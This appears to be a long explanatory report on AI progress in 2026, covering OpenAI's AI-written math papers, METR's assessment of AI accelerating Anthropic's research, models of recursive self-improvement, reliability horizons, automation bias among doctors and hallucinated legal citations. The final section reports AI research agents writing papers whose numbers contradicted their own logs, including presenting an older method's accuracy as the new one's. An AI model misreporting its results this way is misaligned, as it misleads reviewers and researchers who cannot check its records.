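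A year later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each group of results answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

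Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such a version. People have to check the rest, and OpenAI warns that these may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

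OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 math manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own review found the problems in these manuscripts, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The small number of withdrawals is not good evidence that errors are rare, because experts could not have read all the manuscripts in a day.

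Many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of the work more than its correctness. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn why something is true and to find methods that work on other problems, and they can't do either with a proof that nobody can follow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that working through a hard problem can also reveal connections between fields and raise new questions.

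Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard University, who said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. A correct but unreadable proof still settles whether a statement is true, which can save other people years of trying to prove something false, and someone may be able to rewrite it clearly later. The objection therefore shows that proving a theorem is only part of what mathematicians do, not that the model failed at research.

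The model may also have chosen some of the questions in the manuscripts, which would be a more open-ended ability than solving them. Several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were so specific, or went so against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model did choose good questions, that would count against the idea that AI lacks judgment about what is worth studying. But OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked, so the manuscripts are evidence only that the model can solve problems.

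### Why checking makes such a difference

A reliable check helps during reinforcement learning, and it helps again when the trained model works on a new problem, because the model can keep trying until something passes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time would find a proof in 200 attempts with a probability of 98%. But this helps only if the checker can recognise the good attempt. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and wrongly accepts a share f of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

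p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 2% of an agent's attempts are correct, and its checker accepts all of those plus 0.1% of the wrong ones, about 95% of accepted results are correct. If the checker instead accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of accepted results are correct. The same agent can therefore produce mostly right or mostly wrong results, depending on how strict its checker is.

Lean's f is close to zero for the statement it is given. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the one they care about, because it can leave out a difficult case by mistake. In most experimental research, an agent has to rely on its own tests or on AI reviewers, and Fable 5's script shows how badly such a test can fail. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected the papers, but all of them were poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

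Reporting only the successes also does less damage in mathematics than in experimental research. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show how capable it is, but a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. In experimental research, if an agent tests 20 useless treatments at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to work, and a reader who sees only that one will be misled.

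*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that the clearest successes of AI in research paired a model with an automatic check that the model could not override. Code was available for 83% of the 24 systems surveyed, but the random seeds or logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

OpenAI's manuscripts alone offer some support for this explanation. The same model produced proofs that passed a computer check and explanations that experts couldn't follow, and software can't check whether a reader will understand an explanation. The graders in the shadow evaluations also complained about dense, unclear writing, so the weakness appears in both fields.

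The comparison between fields is still rough because OpenAI used an unreleased model and chose which results to publish, while Lee and colleagues tested public models and counted every failure. A fairer test would give one model both kinds of problem and grade every attempt. It could also compare the follow-up problems that ask for a better method with the exploratory ones. If checkability matters, agents should do worse on the exploratory ones.

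A lack of checks also can't explain all the failures. The agents could easily have checked that the number of repetitions in their papers matched their logs, and they knew in advance that the graders would look. Most still made such errors, though the newest agents made them much less often. Developers can train models on criteria like these, as they already do on mathematics and code, so accurate reporting may improve quickly. Training models to choose good experiments or recognize when to abandon a bad idea will be harder unless someone finds a reliable way to score those decisions.

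## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Software can check much of the work in AI research. An engineer who wants a model to train faster can try a change, time it, and keep it if it helps. Agents that can't yet run an open-ended study may therefore still save an AI company a lot of time. It is harder to establish whether the time saved leads to better models sooner, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Until November 2026, the public mostly had to rely on the companies' own claims.

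### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes much of their report, the company gave them information that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

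METR's main result is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates this kind of comparison with an invented example in which a score that used to rise by 15 points a year starts to rise by 30, doubling the pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

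Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express describes three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only part of the uncertainty. Thomas notes that the estimate varied more widely when METR used other methods. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks.

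A German translation of the report, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's reasons why the figure could be wrong. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. It could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025.

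If Anthropic doubled its pace while the best public scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising at their old rate, some of Anthropic's gain could have come from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than making an advance first. Or the whole industry may have sped up, with the gains visible only in unreleased models.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that number very uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

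METR's 80% figure is a judgment, because there was no comparable company working without AI to measure Anthropic against. METR ruled out one rival cause, found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, and weighed the rest. But a company can also change its methods, data and research organisation in the same year. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic credited human research for the jump in scores that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions that are fully its own.

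Outsiders can check little of this. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the key evidence and the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR was free to publish its conclusions and say where they depended on unpublished material. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

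The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in its current view.

### What Anthropic said before

Anthropic had been publishing its own assessments throughout the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the section's conclusion wasn't adequately supported. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

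In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had also become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. By late September, the document for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

In November METR published a second report, about the August one, after reading both its public and private versions. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The numbers are closer than the headlines suggest, because Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's "twice as fast" compares it with the company's own past. By METR's central figures, research in October was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have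 been without AI.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so investors as well as safety researchers had reason to want that analysis.

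### When the loop sustains itself

A laboratory can double its pace of research without setting off a runaway process. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more effort. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when the added research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of making improvements. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR.

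They ask what would happen if a company stopped adding people and computing power, and AI were the only thing still growing. Progress would then keep speeding up if

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The term u is the proportional rise in research effort caused by a one-point increase in models' ECI scores, and k converts improvements in algorithms into ECI points.

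They use 1 for r, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This value already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since it means a laboratory has to double its effort each time efficiency doubles just to keep the same pace. They use 6.5 for k, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if u is above about 0.15. The loop would therefore sustain itself if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, raised the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

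The table shows one example above the threshold and one below it. Both start just after algorithms have doubled in efficiency over eight months, a hypothetical figure close to the historical rate.

| | Loop too weak | Loop strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort per ECI point (u) | 9% | 20% |
| r × u × k | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Research effort after efficiency doubles | about 1.5 times | about 2.3 times |
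| Effort needed to keep the same pace | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time to the next doubling | about 11 months | about 7 months |

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the 9% by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they use it because even that gain falls short of the threshold. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

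A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2. As long as people and computing power keep growing at their old rates, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − s), if r is 1. At half the required strength, AI would eventually double the pace but not raise it further.

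Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a loop might be strong for a time and then weaken. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The whole run becomes only 1.8 times cheaper, and further savings on that part alone can never make the run more than twice as cheap. Researchers may also run short of chips for experiments, even if AI gives them plenty of ideas. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments.

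An AI could also speed up its own improvement mainly through narrow skills, such as tuning algorithms, without getting better at other kinds of research, such as designing a clinical trial. METR's restriction to well-specified tasks is consistent with this possibility.

*Runaway growth* can mean that AI capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, or only that it grows faster than exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the first is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time each round of AI improving AI takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If each round needs a training run of at least a month, at most twelve fit, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

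### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, whose objections to METR's charts came up earlier, set out a broader sceptical case in September in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he sees no sign of acceleration. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be one of the things needed to sustain it. On this view, AI can contribute more every year without progress speeding up.

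Naam also estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their rough figure of 9% would have to be less than twice as large to reach the 15% threshold. The model's result depends heavily on u, which helps explain the gap. The model would give Naam's range if AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 ECI points, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a factor of four.

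METR's report, published less than six weeks later, directly challenges the claim that nothing has accelerated. Naam could not have seen the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. The same data suggest that he underestimates the loop's strength. At a fifth to a tenth of the required strength, the loop should speed up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25. METR's central figures give about 1.7, which corresponds to roughly 0.4 of that strength. This rough calculation assumes that the full effect has already appeared and that nothing else in the company's growth has changed. The loop is stronger if some of the effect is still to come, and may be weaker if Anthropic was partly catching up.

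A strength of 0.4 would still be well below 1, so Naam could be wrong about the acceleration and still be right that there will be no explosion. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether the pace has risen once or will keep rising. METR mentions recent increases in some growth rates, and knowing their size would help settle this, but it isn't public.

METR's data are less useful against Naam's other points. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and cites OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, where the length of tasks that agents can reliably finish has hardly grown. An index made of benchmarks can't be used to test that claim. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the argument about resources either. Compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and nobody has tested how fast Anthropic's models would improve if compute stopped growing.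 METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which counts against Naam, but the evidence for that finding is among the material Anthropic removed.

Naam himself says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

### Feeling faster

People who use AI at work usually report much larger gains than METR found for Anthropic as a whole. The best-known reason to distrust such reports comes from a trial that Joel Becker and three colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

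The trial used AI tools from early 2025, which are long out of date, so its results no longer show how useful AI is. They do still show how badly people can misjudge their own speed. The developers thought that tasks took them 20% less time with AI (1.25 times as fast), but the tasks actually took 19% longer (0.84 times as fast), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

In a later survey of technical workers, published in May, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in its speed. The gap makes sense because people who can work faster also take on tasks they would not have bothered with before. Respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and it covers roughly the period in which AI slowed the developers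 down. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups did different work, but METR sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains than other respondents did.

The figures in the next table measure different things, and people often quote them as if they all answered the same question.

| What it measures | Reported change |
|---|---|
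| Rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| Value of technical workers' own work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Speed of technical workers' own work | 3 times |
| Productivity of Anthropic's engineers with Claude Mythos Preview, by their own account | 4 times |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff with the newest internal model, by their own account | about 12 times |
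| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day | 8 times |

The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and is double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. An error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would only reduce the figure to 8. The difference between individual and company-wide gains is probably a bigger problem. An engineer who becomes 12 times as fast at half of her work, and no faster at the rest, gets only about 1.8 times as much done. Much of the rest may be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which to run.

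Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one that would leave a company indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its staff work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thought as well as in coding. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely at Anthropic, but its author would expect advanced AI much sooner if it were real.

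### Counting code and counting tasks

Lines of code can be counted without relying on anyone's impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because the measure ignores quality, though it says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

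Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much researchers gain from an eightfold increase in code. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he finds a more than twofold gain in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

A simplified example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose research output is proportional to

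code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the weight of coding in research and the amount of other work stays the same. If a is one third, eight times the code doubles the output. If a is one fifth, the output rises by only half. And if agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is four times, and the gain at a weight of one third falls from 2 to about 1.6.

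AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's index put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. The index is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a change in how leniently the models rate would look like a change in automation.

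Even an accurate index of this kind would not measure speed. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people needed no time to supervise it, they could finish the whole job about 1.35 times as fast, because they would do only the remaining 74%. The gain would be smaller if Claude led mostly easy tasks that had never held anyone up, and could be larger if it also ran useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

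OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI's staff find the tools useful enough to justify using chips that could have run experiments instead, but it doesn't measure how much faster they now work.

Anthropic has published a comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, which comes closer to measuring research judgment. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If this result holds up, it would matter more than any count of code, because better decisions could make whole experiments unnecessary. But Anthropic was measuring its own model, as it was with the automation index.

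### Who changed their minds

Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, though he doesn't say how many. The clearest change was at METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They had reasoned that ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on growing compute, so a large speedup would require some other input to grow very fast. After seeing Anthropic's data, most of the staff on the project concluded that the pace of progress had about doubled, but some disagreement remained.

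Other careful forecasts also look low. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, was 8%. A doubling at one company, measured in benchmark scores, makes that tripling look more likely, though it doesn't count as one.

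Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection has all the weaknesses of the index.

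McCandlish and Mowshowitz changed their views only slightly because they already believed most of it. Mowshowitz now expects slightly faster progress and slightly fewer bottlenecks, and was more surprised that other people were surprised. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thinks outsiders missed the change because they see only public models. AI companies also run their models with far more computing power than ordinary users can, so they could get better results even from the same models.

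## What the dispute means for relying on AI in medicine, law and science

A hospital that wants to rely on an AI model needs to know how often the model will be wrong about the hospital's patients, and how many of those errors its doctors will catch. It can't learn either from a rising average score. The model may have improved mostly on cases the hospital never sees, and even a model that has improved at everything can be wrong too often for work that nobody checks.

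### From half the time to almost always

METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. METR's curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), has two unknowns, so these two figures are enough to fix it. At 80% success, (t/h)^b equals 1/4, which gives the steepness:

b = ln 4 / ln(16 / 3.1) = 0.84

At 99% success, (t/h)^b equals 1/99, so the longest task the model would complete 99 times in 100 is

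t = 16 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.84), or about 4 minutes

| Success rate | Length of task, in skilled human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last three rows come from the formula, and the 4-minute figure is extrapolated well beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

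The 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is also only a lower bound. Whether a higher true value would make the model look more reliable depends on the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon were really 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 99% horizon would drop to less than 2 minutes.

The choice of curve matters even more. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It fits about as well as METR's curve, but Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it makes the 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. For Mythos, that would cut the horizon from 4 minutes to 12 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He has given up his earlier model, set out in Forethought's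 *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, in which an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that model would give a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

All these estimates are a tiny fraction of 16 hours. They also come mostly from software tasks, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across other kinds of work, so the 4-minute figure can't be assumed to hold in a clinic or a court.

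The pace of progress affects when a tool might become reliable enough. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon started at 4 minutes and doubled every four months, it would reach an hour in about 15 months. This projection is useful for planning, but not for deciding whether to trust an answer today.

### Rarer errors and weaker checks

A more accurate model can make the final result worse if people check its work less carefully. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 laboratory reports and 10% of them contain an error. The staff are wary and catch 90% of the errors, so 10 faulty reports get through. The next version makes errors in only 3% of reports. The staff now see about 32 good reports for every bad one, start to skim, and catch only half of the errors, so 15 faulty reports get through. To benefit from the new version, the staff would have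 to catch more than two thirds of its errors.

These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured how readily doctors accept wrong advice from AI, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

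Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

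Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice the average. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap comes from a lack of good advice rather than harm from the errors. Even a doctor who spotted an error and ignored ChatGPT went without the good advice that the other group received.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy for over-reliance on AI with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations the doctors saw contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They got both cues together,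 so the trial can't show which of them helped.

In both trials, the doctors who were given faulty advice received it in half of their cases, far more often than doctors would tolerate in practice. Neither trial tested whether doctors pay less attention when errors are rare, so the drop from 90% to 50% in the example is still a guess.

### Citations that reassure doctors

Many AI systems now show their sources so that users can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built one for skin diseases, called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Their paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), describes a study in which 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether the citations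 supported it, and could change their own answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

The averages hide a large difference that depended on the citations.

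| | Doctor saw no supporting citation | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor held firm | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the source supported it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the difference is so large that citations look like a poor safeguard on their own. They did help indicate whether an answer was right. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. The problem is the other 7% of answers with a supporting citation, which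 are wrong even though the doctor has good reason to trust them.

Explanations may not solve this either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

A clinic should change little in response to a claim that AI models in general have got better or worse. It should respond much more to a claim that the version it uses now leaves doses and time limits out of its summaries, because its doctors would then have to go back to the original trials. The clinic would need evidence that wrong advice now misleads its doctors less often, on cases like its own, before checking the AI's answers less.

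### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations, mostly invented citations. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK that month (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

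People who represented themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some entries are only warnings, and for some, nobody confirmed that AI was the cause.

The count is poor evidence that models are getting worse. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. It could also rise because more people now use AI for legal work, and because judges and opposing lawyers know to look for fakes.

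In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief didn't exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation, and so did his next filing. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes.

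The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. If each round had independently caught 80% of the fakes, fewer than 1 in 100 would have survived all three. For 14 to survive, the draft would have needed about 1,750 fakes. The rounds must have caught far less than 80% each, or kept missing the same fakes. Looking up each case in a court database would have been an independent check, because whether a case appears there doesn't depend on how plausible its citation looks.

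Tools made for lawyers reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents. Those tools have probably improved since, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. The case involved a lawyer who admitted using one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel.

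Even if models stopped inventing cases, someone would still have to read the real cases to find misdescriptions of them. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports on an analysis of 3,609 errors in US filings, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

Even a large improvement would not make it safe for lawyers to skip checking a model's citations, because one brief contains many. If a model invents 1% of citations, a brief with 60 of them has a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. The chance falls to 6% if the model invents 0.1%, and to 1% only if it invents no more than about one in 6,000. If software looked up every case automatically, a lawyer could reasonably stop checking by hand whether the cases exist and spend the time checking whether they support the argument.

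Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whichever tool supplied the citations. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, and makes the level of checking depend on the tool and the task. One state's amended court rules require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Courts haven't agreed on further requirements. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a general rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, but decided against it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and told lawyers who learn of such an error to alert the court at once and disclose its source.

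Judges make the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi order, drafted by a law clerk with AI, that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law under challenge and relied on declarations by people who didn't exist. The Fifth Circuit gave the case to another judge in October. Lawyers who count on a court to catch errors may therefore find new ones in its orders.

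### What peer reviewers can't see

A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but a scientist reviewing a paper written with AI often can't check its most important claims. When nine AI agents wrote 135 papers on follow-up problems set by scientists, 85 of the papers reported numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. Reviewers usually see only the paper, not those records. One agent reported an older method's accuracy as that of the new method meant to beat it, and nothing in the text would have looked wrong to a reviewer.

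Peer review also misses errors that are easy to check for. Fake references have appeared in thousands of published biomedical papers, though any reviewer could have searched for the titles. Reviewers tend to assume that authors have read the works they cite, but they can no longer rely on this when authors use AI.

The claim that agents have recently improved at reporting their work is the one most likely to change practice. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the integrity check 11 times out of 15, while most older agents' papers never passed. At that rate, about 27 of every 100 such papers would misreport something, but with only 15 papers checked, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 55 in 100. The failure rate is too high and too uncertain for a journal to trust the papers' numbers without checking them. If later models failed only once in several hundred papers, a journal could inspect a random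 sample instead of every submission.

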